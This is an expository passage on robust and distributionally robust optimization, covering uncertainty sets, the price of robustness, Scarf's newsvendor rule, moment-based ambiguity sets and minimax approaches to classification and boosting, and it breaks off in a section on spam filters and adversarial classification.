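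Ben-Tal and Nemirovski thought Soyster's set extremely conservative, because all the coefficients are rarely at their worst together. They preferred an ellipsoid. Write $a_j=\bar a_j+\delta_ju_j$ and require $\sum_j u_j^2\le\Omega^2$, so that one coefficient can be far off only if the others are not. The extra flour is then $\sum_j u_j\delta_jx_j$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality it is largest when the $u_j$ are proportional to the $\delta_jx_j$, which gives

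$$\sum_j \bar a_jx_j+\Omega\sqrt{\sum_j\delta_j^2x_j^2}\ \le b$$

With $\Omega=1$ the baker's reserve is $\sqrt{4+9+36}=7$ kg. The square root makes this constraint *conic quadratic* rather than linear, but interior-point algorithms solve such problems with about as much computation as linear programs of similar size. El Ghaoui, with Lebret and Oustry, independently developed the robust counterpart at about the same time.

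With the square-root reserve, the constraint fails with probability below $e^{-\Omega^2/2}$ if the errors are random, independent, symmetric and never larger than $\delta_j$. At $\Omega=6$ this is less than one in ten million. For 200 terms of equal size, the ellipsoid with $\Omega=6$ needs only 42 percent of the reserve that intervals need. For the baker's three products, it would need a reserve of 42 kg, although at most 11 kg could be missing. With few terms, it is therefore better to intersect the ellipsoid with the intervals.

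An ellipsoid can provide this protection without containing any outcome that could occur. In an example by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, an investor divides $1 among 150 shares whose average yearly returns rise from 15 to 20 percent, and the more profitable shares are riskier. Each share ends the year either a fixed amount above its average or the same amount below. An investor who looks only at averages buys only the share with the highest average, and either gains 49 percent or loses 9 percent. With Soyster's intervals she buys only the share with the lowest average, which returns 15 percent on average and never less than 12.7 percent. With an ellipsoid of radius 1.5 she spreads her money evenly and earns 17.5 percent on average, and in 3,600 simulated years she never earned less than 11 percent. Every possible combination of returns lies at a distance of $\sqrt{150}$, about 12, from the ellipsoid's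 centre. The set is used here to calculate a sensible reserve, and the calculation relies on independent errors, so an investor whose shares all fall together would not have this protection. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, therefore recommend this use only when there are strong reasons to believe that the errors are random and that very large ones are rare.

### A budget for bad luck

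The square root is a nuisance when the decisions must be whole numbers, as when the baker can only buy flour by the sack. Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, kept the problem linear. Their planner chooses a number $\Gamma$, the *budget of uncertainty*, and protects herself against every case in which at most $\Gamma$ coefficients are at their worst. The reserve for a given plan is the answer to a small linear program:

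$$\max_{z}\ \Big\{\sum_j\delta_j|x_j|z_j\ :\ 0\le z_j\le1,\ \ \sum_jz_j\le\Gamma\Big\}$$

Here $z_j$ is the error in coefficient $j$ as a fraction of its maximum. For the baker with $\Gamma=2$, the errors for white and rye loaves both reach their maximum in the worst case, so the reserve is 6 + 3 = 9 kg.

Every linear program has a *dual*, a second linear program built from the same numbers. The dual of this one is to minimize $\Gamma\lambda+\sum_jp_j$ over non-negative $\lambda$ and $p_j$ that satisfy $\lambda+p_j\ge\delta_j|x_j|$ for each $j$. Any such $\lambda$ and $p_j$ give a reserve that is large enough, because

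$$\sum_j\delta_j|x_j|z_j\ \le\ \sum_j(\lambda+p_j)z_j\ \le\ \Gamma\lambda+\sum_jp_j$$

By linear programming duality, the smallest of these reserves equals the largest possible shortfall. The baker can take $\lambda=3$, a flat reserve of 3 kg for each of two bad recipes, and add $p=3$ for the white loaves, whose error is 3 kg larger than the flat reserve. The total is again $2 \cdot 3 + 3 = 9$ kg.

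Duality helps because it turns a maximum into a minimum. To show that a maximum stays below a limit, the planner must check every case, but to show that a minimum does, she needs only one example. She can therefore add $\lambda$ and the $p_j$ to her list of decisions and let the software look for the example:

$$\sum_j\bar a_jx_j+\Gamma\lambda+\sum_jp_j\le b,\qquad \lambda+p_j\ge\delta_j|x_j|,\qquad \lambda,\,p_j\ge0$$

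With 200 uncertain coefficients and non-negative decisions, this takes 201 extra variables and 200 extra inequalities. The interval set alone has $2^{200}$ corners.

| Baker's uncertainty set | Reserve | Flour in store |
|---|---|---|
| None (the recipes are exact) | 0 kg | 110 kg |
| Budget, Γ = 1 | 6 kg | 116 kg |
| Ellipsoid, Ω = 1 | 7 kg | 117 kg |
| Budget, Γ = 2 | 9 kg | 119 kg |
| Intervals | 11 kg | 121 kg |

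The same argument works for any linear constraint if the set is bounded and has a manageable description. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski prove that the resulting problem is a linear program when linear inequalities describe the set, and a conic quadratic program when ellipsoids do. In both cases the new problem is only moderately larger than the description of the set.

For constraints that are quadratic in the decision, even independent intervals can make the exact counterpart NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. Planners then use an approximation that accepts only robust decisions. Any decision it rejects would not be robust if the intervals were π/2, or about 1.57, times as wide.

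### How much damage small errors do

PILOT4 is a linear program with 1,000 variables from NETLIB, a public library of test problems. One of its constraints requires a weighted sum to be at least 23.4. The coefficients, such as 8.598819, describe technical processes, and nobody could know them to seven digits. A commercial solver's optimal solution meets the constraint exactly, with one term adding about 104,958 and the others subtracting about 104,935. If the coefficients of those other terms are off by 0.1 percent in the wrong direction, the sum falls short by 105, or 450 percent of the required value. Ben-Tal and colleagues also tried random errors of up to 0.1 percent. The constraint failed in half of 1,000 trials, and the shortfall was more than 150 percent of the required value in 18 percent of the trials.

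To find out how common this is, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski took 90 linear programs from the library. They treated a coefficient as exact if it appeared in an equation or was a fraction with a denominator of at most 100. They changed all other coefficients at random by up to 0.01 percent and checked whether the original optimal solution still satisfied the constraints. In 13 of the 90 programs, the solution violated some constraint by more than 50 percent of its required value. In six of those, the violation exceeded 100 percent, and in PILOT4 it reached 210,000 percent.

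Most of the programs therefore had no violation of that size, but a planner can't tell from the usual solution whether hers is one of the 13. One weakness of the study is that Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had to guess from a number's appearance whether it was uncertain. The errors were also simulated, so the counts measure how sensitive the solutions are, not how often real plans failed.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's second example is an antenna made of 40 concentric rings. The designer chooses how strongly to amplify each ring so that the antenna responds nearly uniformly within 13 degrees of the vertical and as little as possible at angles from 0 to 70 degrees above the horizontal. The largest response in that lower range is called the *sidelobe level*. They compared the usual design with two robust ones, built to withstand errors of 0.1 percent in the amplification, and simulated each design 100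 times with random errors.

| Design | Sidelobe level, no errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | **0.018** | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Robust, intervals | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.108 to 0.115 |
| Robust, ellipsoid | 0.065 | **0.065 to 0.066** | **0.066 to 0.071** |

If built exactly as specified, the robust designs are between 3.6 and 6 times worse than the usual one, but nobody could build the usual one accurately enough to benefit. Errors of a thousandth change its response by hundreds, so it must add and subtract terms whose sizes total hundreds of thousands, as in PILOT4.

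### The price of robustness

The amount by which protection worsens the objective is usually called the price of robustness, after the title of Bertsimas and Sim's paper. In the NETLIB study, protection against errors of 0.1 percent never worsened the objective by more than 1 percent, and Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, concluded that the robust solutions "nearly lose nothing in optimality".

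Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, explain why protecting against uncertain data can worsen the objective so little. Practical problems often have a large set of nearly optimal solutions. The usual method returns a point on the edge of this set, where a small change in the data can make the solution very bad, while the robust counterpart leads to a point well inside it. Their example is a cantilever arm made of thin bars, designed to be as stiff as possible under one given force. A stray force a tenth as large, acting elsewhere, made the arm more than 3,000 times less stiff. The robust design withstood all such forces and was only 0.24 percent less stiff under the main one.

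Protecting against larger errors worsens the objective more. Roos and den Hertog (2018), in *Reducing conservatism in Robust Optimization*, cite another result from the 2000 study. When the coefficients could be off by 1 percent, 27 of the 90 usual solutions severely broke a constraint, and protection made the objective up to 10 percent worse. In both results, the largest loss in the objective is about ten times the size of the errors. Whether a 10 percent loss is acceptable depends on how serious a failure would be. Some robust counterparts also have no solution.

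Bertsimas and Sim measured how the price falls when the planner accepts a small risk. In their knapsack problem, she chooses from 200 items the collection with the greatest value whose total weight stays under a limit, and the weights are uncertain. Protection against all 200 weights being at their worst cost 5.5 percent of the value. With a budget of about 37, the price was 1.54 percent, and the probability of exceeding the limit was at most 0.57 percent. This bound assumes independent and symmetric errors. For a constraint with $n$ uncertain coefficients it is roughly

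$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Gamma-1}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The necessary budget therefore grows only with the square root of $n$, because independent errors in a long sum tend to cancel. In a short sum they don't have much chance to. With ten uncertain coefficients, the same bound needs a budget of about 9, which is nearly full protection. PILOT4 has few uncertain coefficients in each constraint, and protecting it fully against larger errors than those in the NETLIB study cost about 3.6 percent, with little to gain from a smaller budget.

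Robust optimization is conservative partly because it treats each constraint separately. Suppose the baker supplies ten cafés and must decide tonight how many loaves to set aside for each. She knows that at most three of them will order more than usual tomorrow. Each café's order is a separate constraint, and any café could be one of the three, so she has to set aside the maximum for all ten, even though at most three will need it. Roos and den Hertog show that this happens whenever a budget applies to quantities that each appear in a different constraint.

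Another part comes from the assumption that she must decide everything in advance. If she could bake tonight and divide the loaves in the morning, she would need extra bread for only three cafés. Ben-Tal and colleagues let some decisions depend on data that arrive later, usually through a linear rule because the general problem is too hard to solve. Similarly, a power grid operator chooses a day ahead which power stations to start, then adjusts their output once demand is known. Bertsimas, Litvinov, Sun and colleagues (2013) modelled this choice for the real system of New England's grid operator, using a budgeted set for demand. In their simulations, the robust schedules cost less on average than the usual practice of holding a fixed reserve, and their cost varied less from case to case. The price of robustness was therefore negative relative to this rule of thumb, but the study did not compare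 the robust schedules with the best schedule for a known distribution.

Roos and den Hertog propose dropping the requirement that every constraint be hard. They add up the violations of all the constraints and cap the expected total under the worst distribution with a given range, mean and average distance from the mean. For constraints with uncertain limits, that distribution puts all its probability on the lowest value, the mean and the highest value. They tested the method on NETLIB problems with errors of up to 1 percent. On some of these problems, full protection worsened the objective by more than 4 percent, while their method removed over half of the violation and worsened the objective by 0.1 percent.

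## Decisions that hold for every distribution with the same mean and variance

Roos and den Hertog's cap needs only the range of a distribution, its mean and its average distance from the mean. Herbert Scarf worked with similarly limited information in 1958. A planner can often estimate a mean and a variance from a few dozen observations, but she can't estimate the whole distribution, least of all the rare large values that determine how much stock she needs. So she looks for the plan with the best worst case among all distributions with that mean and variance. Statisticians call the mean the first *moment* of a distribution and the average square the second, so a set of distributions defined by these values is called a *moment ambiguity set*.

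### Scarf's order

Suppose the baker sells cakes at a price $r$, each cake costs her $c$, and leftovers are worthless. Demand $D$ has mean μ and standard deviation σ. If she bakes $q$ cakes, her expected profit is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r\min(q,D)-cq\,]=r\mu-cq-r\,\mathbb{E}(D-q)^+$$

where $(D-q)^+$ is the number of customers she turns away. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem. Only the last term depends on the shape of the distribution, so the opponent tries to make the average number of disappointed customers as large as possible.

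Gallego and Moon gave a short derivation in 1993. The number of customers turned away equals half of $|D-q|+(D-q)$. The average of $D-q$ is fixed at $\mu-q$. The average of $|D-q|$ can't exceed the square root of the average of $(D-q)^2$, which is $s=\sqrt{\sigma^2+(q-\mu)^2}$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}(D-q)^+\le\tfrac12\big(s-(q-\mu)\big)$$

The two sides are equal only if demand is always the same distance from $q$, so the worst-case demand takes only the values $q-s$ and $q+s$. Since its mean is $\mu$, it takes the higher value with probability $\frac12\big(1-\frac{q-\mu}{s}\big)$.

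The baker now puts this bound into her profit and looks for the best $q$. The slope is zero where $(q-\mu)/s=(r-2c)/r$, which gives Scarf's rule:

$$q^*=\mu+\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{r-c}{c}}-\sqrt{\frac{c}{r-c}}\right)$$

Her guaranteed expected profit is $\mu(r-c)-\sigma\sqrt{c(r-c)}$. Du, Han and Zuluaga (2012), in *A distribution-free risk-reward newsvendor model*, interpret the first term as the profit from average demand and the second as a loss due to incomplete information. But much of that loss comes from variation in demand and would remain if she knew the distribution.

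With μ = 100, σ = 30, $r$ = €10 and $c$ = €4, the rule gives about 106 cakes, while a baker who assumed normal demand would make about 108. The worst demand for 106 cakes is 75 or 76 customers on 60 percent of days and 137 on the rest, which gives the baker an expected profit of €453. If demand is normal, her expected profit from 106 cakes is €484, only 14 cents less than from the best order.

The two orders differ much more when running out is expensive compared with overstocking. If a cake cost 10 cents, the rule would give about 248 cakes and the normal model 170. The worst demand distribution for an order of 248 cakes has 97 customers on 99% of days and 398 on the rest. If demand is normally distributed, the extra 78 cakes reduce her expected profit by about €7, but they raise her worst-case expected profit from €952 to €960.

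The derivation breaks down for small orders, because $q-s$ would be negative and demand can't be. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, restate Scarf's result for this case. When $q$ is below $(\mu^2+\sigma^2)/2\mu$, here 54.5 cakes, the worst distribution no longer depends on the order. It puts probability $\sigma^2/(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$ on no customers at all and the rest on $(\mu^2+\sigma^2)/\mu$. For the baker these are 8.3 percent and 109 customers. Each cake then sells with probability 91.7 percent and brings in €9.17 on average, so if it costs more than that she should bake nothing. In general the rule is to order nothing when

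$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu}>\sqrt{\frac{r-c}{c}}$$

### A parabola above the loss

In 1966 Jitka Žáčková, who later published as Jitka Dupačová, studied linear programs with random data as games of this kind, in which the planner knows only some features of the distribution, such as its mean and range. These games were hard to solve computationally when many quantities were random. Scarf's opponent chooses the distribution of a single quantity, but an investor with shares in 30 companies faces an opponent who can choose any joint distribution of 30 returns that has the known features.

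The solution was to search for a curve instead of the worst distribution. In the baker's problem, the parabola $(d-q+s)^2/4s$ is never below the number of customers turned away at demand $d$, and equals it only at $q-s$ and $q+s$. The parabola's average depends only on the mean and variance of demand, so it is the same for every distribution in the set. That average is $\frac12(s-(q-\mu))$, which proves the bound again without mentioning any particular distribution. Finding the parabola of this kind with the lowest average is the dual of finding the worst distribution, much as Bertsimas and Sim's extra variables were the dual of finding the worst set of coefficients.

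With many uncertain quantities, the parabola becomes a quadratic function of all of them, and the planner must keep it at or above the loss everywhere. A quadratic $ad^2+bd+e$ is non-negative for every $d$ exactly when $a$ and $e$ are non-negative and $4ae\ge b^2$, which means that the matrix $\begin{pmatrix} a & b/2 \\ b/2 & e \end{pmatrix}$ is *positive semidefinite*. The same equivalence holds for quadratics in any number of variables. A problem with a linear objective and conditions of this type is a *semidefinite program*, and interior-point algorithms solve moderately large ones reliably. Bertsimas and Popescu used such programs to compute worst-case bounds from any fixed list of moments, not just the first two.

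El Ghaoui, Oks and Oustry applied the method to finance in 2003. Suppose an investor wants to know the loss that she will exceed with a probability of at most 5 percent. If returns are normal, that loss is 1.64 standard deviations worse than the mean. To cover every distribution with the same mean and variance, it must be $\sqrt{0.95/0.05}$, or about 4.36, standard deviations worse. The minimax probability machine, a classifier, uses the same bound. The 2003 paper also allows the mean and covariance to vary within given limits.

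### When the mean and variance are estimates

Those limits matter because an investor has to estimate both. *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (2021) describes portfolios that perform far worse in use than on the data behind them because of errors in the estimated means and covariances. Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, built an ambiguity set that allows for these errors and linked its size to the amount of data. Let $\xi$ be the vector of uncertain quantities, and $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ its mean and covariance matrix in the sample. The set contains every distribution that satisfies

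$$P(\xi\in S)=1$$
$$(\mathbb{E}\xi-\hat\mu)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbb{E}\xi-\hat\mu)\le\gamma_1$$
$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\xi-\hat\mu)(\xi-\hat\mu)^{\top}\big]\preceq(1+\gamma_2)\,\hat\Sigma$$

The first condition keeps $\xi$ in a region $S$ of possible values. The second puts the true mean inside an ellipsoid around the estimate. The third limits the spread around the estimated mean in every direction. The notation $A\preceq B$ means that $B-A$ is positive semidefinite.

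For one product, if the baker's data cover 100 mornings with an average of 100 customers and a standard deviation of 30, the standard error of her mean is 3. If she sets $\gamma_1$ = 0.04, the true mean can be anywhere from 94 to 106, two standard errors either way. If she sets $\gamma_2$ = 0.2, the average squared distance from 100 can be as high as 1,080 instead of 900, so the standard deviation can reach about 33. The third condition has no lower limit, so the set also includes distributions with less spread than the data show.

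Delage (2011), in *On a Class of Uncertainty Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, works through the reformulation for an investor whose satisfaction with a profit is the minimum of several linear functions of it, a standard way to represent risk aversion. A quadratic function must stay on the required side of each of these functions throughout $S$. If linear inequalities describe $S$, each requirement becomes one matrix condition, and the whole problem is a semidefinite program. The software package RSOME includes this problem as a worked example, *Distributionally Robust Portfolio under Moment Uncertainty*.

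The guarantee is about samples of a finite size. Suppose that the $M$ observations are independent draws from one distribution and that $S$ fits in a ball of radius $R$. Then the set contains the true distribution with probability greater than $1-\delta$ if

$$\gamma_1=O\!\left(\frac{R^2}{M}\log\frac1\delta\right),\qquad \gamma_2=O\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\sqrt M}\sqrt{\log\frac1\delta}\right)$$

The largest permitted error in the mean is proportional to $\sqrt{\gamma_1}$. Quadrupling the number of observations therefore halves both this error and the allowance for the covariance.

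As the planner collects more data, though, the set shrinks to all distributions with the true mean and no more than the true covariance, not to the true distribution alone. A baker with records of a million mornings would still make 248 of the ten-cent cakes, although she could look up in them how often more than 170 people come.

Delage compared the robust portfolio with one that treated past returns as the exact distribution, using 30 shares from 1992 to 2007. Over 300 experiments, the robust portfolio did better 79 percent of the time, and the average improvement was 67 percent. Share returns are not independent draws from a fixed distribution, so the test covers conditions that the guarantee doesn't. However, the comparison was weak, because treating past returns as exact is a textbook case of overfitting. A simple rule such as holding equal amounts of every share might also have beaten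 that portfolio.

In his second application, Delage estimates what it is worth to know the full distribution. Airlines sign contracts for aircraft 10 to 20 years ahead, before they know fares, rental costs or lease prices. They can rearrange their flights once these are known, so variation can only help an airline that cares about average profit, and the worst distribution in the set has no variation. The robust fleet is therefore the best fleet for the average scenario. For 535 flights and 13 types of aircraft, finding it took 30 seconds, compared with 6 hours for a stochastic program with 100 scenarios. Under any distribution with the same mean and covariance, the fleet's profit was within 8 percent of the best possible. In the two smaller cases the limits were 6 and 1 percent. Delage concluded that these airlines would waste money if they spent more than 8 percent of their profits on a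 better model of the future.

### The objection to two-point demand

No shop has demand that is 97 on most days and 398 on the others. Das and colleagues quote Wang, Glynn and Ye, who call worst-case distributions in this approach "often unrealistic" and worry that the resulting decisions do poorly in likelier scenarios. The difficulty comes from how little a mean and a variance determine. All the distributions in this table have mean 100 and standard deviation 30:

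| Demand | Best order if a cake costs €4 | Best order if a cake costs €0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 108 | 170 |
| Lognormal (skewed towards high values) | 103 | 190 |
| 97 on 99 percent of days, otherwise 398 | 97 | anything from 97 to 398 |
| Unknown (Scarf's rule) | 106 | 248 |

The objection matters little at ordinary margins if demand is roughly bell-shaped. According to Das and colleagues, Scarf found his order very close to the order for approximately Poisson demand when the ratio $(r-c)/r$ was between 0.05 and 0.95, and Gallego and Moon found little loss of profit under normal demand. Wang, Glynn and Ye found larger differences for exponential demand, which is skewed and has a standard deviation equal to its mean.

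The rule can forgo a substantial profit there. Let the mean be 100 customers, the price €10 and the cost €5.50. Since σ/μ = 1 exceeds $\sqrt{4.5/5.5}$ = 0.90, the baker closes the shop under the rule. If demand is exponential, she could have baked 60 cakes and earned €121 a day on average. A planner who finds this too cautious can minimize her largest regret instead of her largest loss, or use more information to narrow the set. Popescu added the assumptions of symmetry and a single peak. Singh and Zhang (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Newsvendor with Moment Constraints*, also limited how far the distribution could move from the observed data. On monthly US sales of Tesla cars, their order approached Scarf's, about 12,930 cars, as they relaxed this limit.

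Das and colleagues reply that the planner uses the order and not the distribution, and that the order makes sense for a plausible kind of demand. Take any known distribution and raise the order by one unit. The average number of customers turned away falls by the probability that demand exceeds the order. If we apply this relation to Scarf's bound, we get the distribution that would produce the bound at every order:

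$$F^*(w)=\frac12\left(1+\frac{w-\mu}{\sqrt{(w-\mu)^2+\sigma^2}}\right)\quad\text{for } w\ge\frac{\mu^2+\sigma^2}{2\mu}$$

This is a Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, cut off at the lower end, and the remaining probability is at zero. A baker who believed demand followed this distribution would choose Scarf's order at any price and cost. Müller and Stoyan had noticed this for demand that could be negative, and Gallego had applied it to inventories.

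$F^*$ has infinite variance, so it isn't in Scarf's set. It is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under the normal curve. Under $F^*$, the baker gets more than 170 customers on about 4 percent of days, compared with 1 percent under the normal model. Das and colleagues cite evidence that some real demand has heavy tails. They also show that when the planner knows the mean and the average of $D^\alpha$ for some α > 1, her robust order at high margins is optimal for demand with a power-law tail of index α. In their simulations, which mixed a little heavy-tailed demand into exponential or lognormal demand, the robust order did better at high margins than the order that was optimal for the unmixed distribution.

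This is a good defence of large orders for cheap goods that must not run out, and it gives the baker something to check in her records. It is a weaker defence of closing the shop, because $F^*$ puts probability $\sigma^2/(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$ on a day without customers, which is one half if $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are those of exponential demand.

### Planners who dislike risk

Scarf's baker cares only about her average profit. Later authors made her risk-averse and reached conflicting conclusions about how much she should order. Natarajan and colleagues (2011) used *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average over a set share of outcomes, such as the worst 5%, and found that a more risk-averse planner always orders less. Du and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation from the expected profit. In their formula, greater aversion moves the order towards the mean from either side,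 so a planner with expensive stock orders more as her aversion grows, until it is so strong that she orders nothing.

Li, Mao and Valimoradi (2025), in *Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free Newsvendor Problem*, blame the standard deviation. It counts an unusually good day as risk, so a planner who uses it can prefer a plan that never earns more and sometimes earns less. They derived the order for every *coherent* preference in a large class, those that reweight probabilities towards bad outcomes and so can't make this mistake. One such preference adds to the expected loss a multiple of the average distance from the median loss. With μ = 100, σ = 30 and a price of €10, the formulas give these orders:

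| What the baker optimizes in the worst case | Cost €3 | Cost €7 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected profit (Scarf) | 113 | 87 |
| Average profit on the worst 90 percent of days (CVaR) | 108 | 84 |
| Expected profit minus half the standard deviation | 111 | 89 |
| Expected loss plus 0.2 times the distance from the median | 116 | 83 |

Li and colleagues found that a risk-averse planner may order more when stock is cheap, to hedge against lost sales, but always orders less when it is expensive. The last row shows this pattern. Her worst-case demand distribution can also have more than two values. In that row, at a cost of €3, it has three, about 73, 95 and 138 customers. If her preferences reweight probabilities smoothly, it can be continuous.

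## Classifiers trained as a game against an opponent

Scarf's opponent chooses how many customers come to a shop. In the 1990s and 2000s, machine learning researchers used similar opponents to train *classifiers*, programs that sort cases into classes such as spam and legitimate e-mail. They argued that standard training ignores distribution shift, including changes that people make in response to the classifier. A few of these opponents represent real people, such as spammers who rewrite messages to get past a filter, and the rest are mathematical devices for obtaining a guarantee.

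Most of these classifiers are linear. They multiply each *feature* of a case (a measured property, such as how often a word occurs) by a weight, add the results and a constant, and choose the class by the sign of the total. The usual benchmark was the *support vector machine* (SVM), which chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimize

$$c\,\|w\|+\sum_i\max\{1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b),\,0\}$$

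Here $x_i$ holds the features of training example $i$, and $y_i$ is its class, +1 or −1. The sum adds up each example's *hinge loss*, which is zero when the score is on the correct side by at least 1 and grows linearly as the score moves the wrong way. The first term is a *regularization* penalty, which discourages large weights so that the classifier doesn't fit chance patterns in the training data. A worst-case method is worth the added complexity only if it performs better than this simpler regularization.

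### Two classes with known means and covariances

In the *minimax probability machine*, the opponent chooses each class's distribution from a moment ambiguity set that fixes the class's mean and covariance matrix. The classifier is the linear boundary that minimizes the larger of the two classes' worst-case error rates.

With one feature, the worst case follows from a parabola, as it did for Scarf. Suppose the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in some class, and the classifier errs whenever it is at least $d$, with $d>0$. The parabola

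$$\left(\frac{dt+1}{d^2+1}\right)^2$$

is never negative, and it is at least 1 when $t\ge d$. Its average is therefore at least the error rate. That average is $(d^2+1)/(d^2+1)^2$ for every distribution in the set, so the error rate is at most $1/(1+d^2)$. The opponent can reach this limit by putting probability $1/(1+d^2)$ on the value $d$ and the rest on $-1/d$.

Suppose a spam score averages 20 for legitimate mail, with a standard deviation of 5, and 50 for spam, with a standard deviation of 10. A cut-off at 30 is two standard deviations from both means, so at most a fifth of either class can fall on the wrong side. If both classes were normally distributed, 2.3 percent of each would.

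With many features, the classifier must also choose the direction $a$ in which to measure. If the classes have means $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ and covariances $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_y$, the best cut-off along $a$ lies the same number of standard deviations from both means. That number is

$$\kappa(a)=\frac{a\cdot(\bar x-\bar y)}{\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma_x a}+\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma_y a}}$$

and the worst-case error is $1/(1+\kappa^2)$. Finding the best direction is a conic quadratic problem, and Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, in *Minimax Probability Machine*, put the work at about that of training an SVM. They also show that assuming normal distributions leads to the same boundary and only raises the predicted accuracy. The opponent's freedom to choose strange shapes affects the guarantee but not the decision.

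They tested the method on five standard data sets, training on 90 percent of the cases. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 50 random splits. The curved boundaries come from a Gaussian *kernel*, a function that lets a linear method work on transformed features.

| Data set | Guarantee, linear | Minimax, linear | SVM, linear | Guarantee, curved | Minimax, curved | SVM, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
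| Twonorm (artificial) | 80.2 | **96.0** | 95.6 | 83.6 | 97.2 | **97.4** |
| Breast cancer | 84.4 | **97.2** | 92.6 | 92.7 | 97.3 | **98.5** |
| Ionosphere | 63.3 | 85.4 | **87.8** | 89.9 | **93.0** | 91.5 |
| Diabetes | 31.2 | **73.8** | 70.1 | 33.0 | 74.6 | **75.3** |
| Sonar | 62.4 | 75.1 | **75.9** | 87.1 | **89.8** | 86.7 |

The minimax classifier was more accurate than the SVM in five of the ten comparisons. Four of the ten gaps are smaller than one percentage point, and the paper gives no standard errors. The minimax classifier's accuracy always exceeded its guaranteed minimum, but for diabetes that minimum is below 50%. The guarantee also treats the estimated means and covariances as exact. *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002), the longer version of the paper, adds a correction for errors in these estimates. The opponent is purely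 a mathematical device, since nobody chooses the distribution of tumour measurements to defeat a classifier.

### Minimax forecasts and maximum entropy

A forecaster who knows only some averages can play the same game. Suppose the baker must publish a probability for each level of demand, and her loss is $-\log_2$ of the probability she assigned to the level that occurs. She knows only that demand averages 12.5 customers, as in her notebook.

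*Entropy* measures how uncertain a distribution is. Among distributions with this average, the one with the highest entropy gives 10, 20 and 30 customers probabilities of 78.8, 17.4 and 3.8 percent. If she publishes it, her loss is 0.34 on a day with 10 customers and rises by about 2.18 for every ten more customers. Her expected loss therefore depends only on the average demand, and it is 0.89 whichever distribution the opponent chooses. If she publishes any other forecast, the opponent can choose the maximum-entropy distribution, and her expected loss is then more than 0.89, because the best forecast under a known distribution is that distribution itself.

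Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, extend this link to other losses. They define the entropy of a distribution as the lowest expected loss achievable under it. The maximum-entropy distribution is then the least favourable one, and under some regularity conditions the best decision against it is the minimax decision. This result gives a reason to use maximum entropy.

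Logistic regression, one of the most common classifiers, solves such a game. It gives the minimax forecast of the class under the logarithmic loss when the opponent must keep the observed inputs and match the data on the frequency of each class and the average of each feature within each class.

### Boosting and the weights on training examples

*Boosting* combines many poor rules into a good one. *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) describes it as a repeated game between a *booster*, which puts weights on the training examples, and a *weak learner*, which responds with a rule. The weak learner needs to be only slightly better than a coin toss. For some fixed $\gamma>0$ and any weights, its rule must misclassify at most a share $\tfrac12-\gamma$ of the total weight.

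Suppose three rules each misclassify a different one of three messages. However the booster weights the messages, some message has at most a third of the total weight, and the weak learner can choose the rule that errs only on that message. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of play doesn't matter, so some blend of the rules has at most a third of its votes wrong on every message. An equal blend does this, and its majority vote classifies all three messages correctly. In general, if the weak learner always achieves weighted error at most $\tfrac12-\gamma$ for some $\gamma>0$, some weighted vote of its rules is right on every training example.

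To find such a vote, the booster starts with equal weights. After each round it multiplies the weight of every example that the rule classified correctly by a number β between 0 and 1, so the difficult examples gain weight relative to the others. Freund and Schapire prove that a player who updates weights in this way does nearly as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight. With $n$ options and $T$ rounds, the average loss per round exceeds that of the best choice by at most

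$$\Delta_T=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{T}}+\frac{\ln n}{T}$$

The booster's options are the $n$ examples, and its loss in a round is the total weight of the examples that the rule classifies correctly, which is always at least $\tfrac12+\gamma$. The bound then implies that each example was classified correctly in at least a fraction $\tfrac12+\gamma-\Delta_T$ of the rounds. Once $\Delta_T$ falls below $\gamma$, a majority vote of the rules classifies all $n$ examples correctly. With 1,000 examples and $\gamma = 0.1$, this takes at most 1,517 rounds.

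This opponent is part of the algorithm and may choose any distribution over the training examples, including one that puts all its weight on a single example. The theorem covers only those examples, so it doesn't show that boosting beats a regularized classifier on new cases. It also assumes that the labels are correct. If a label is wrong, the rules keep disagreeing with it and the example's weight keeps rising, whereas Huber's estimator would limit the example's influence. *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning* (Schapire, 2002) surveys the later theory, including a connection between boosting and logistic regression.

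### Spammers who pay for every change

Spam filters have human opponents. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled a spammer who faces a *naive Bayes* filter. This filter gives each feature $x_i$ of a message the score

$$L_i(x_i)=\ln\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid\text{legitimate})}$$

and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. The spammer can change a feature from $x_i$ to $x_i'$ at a cost $W_i(x_i,x_i')$. If a message exceeds the threshold by $g$, the cheapest disguise solves

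$$\min_{x'}\ \sum_iW_i(x_i,x_i')\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\big(L_i(x_i)-L_i(x_i')\big)\ge g$$

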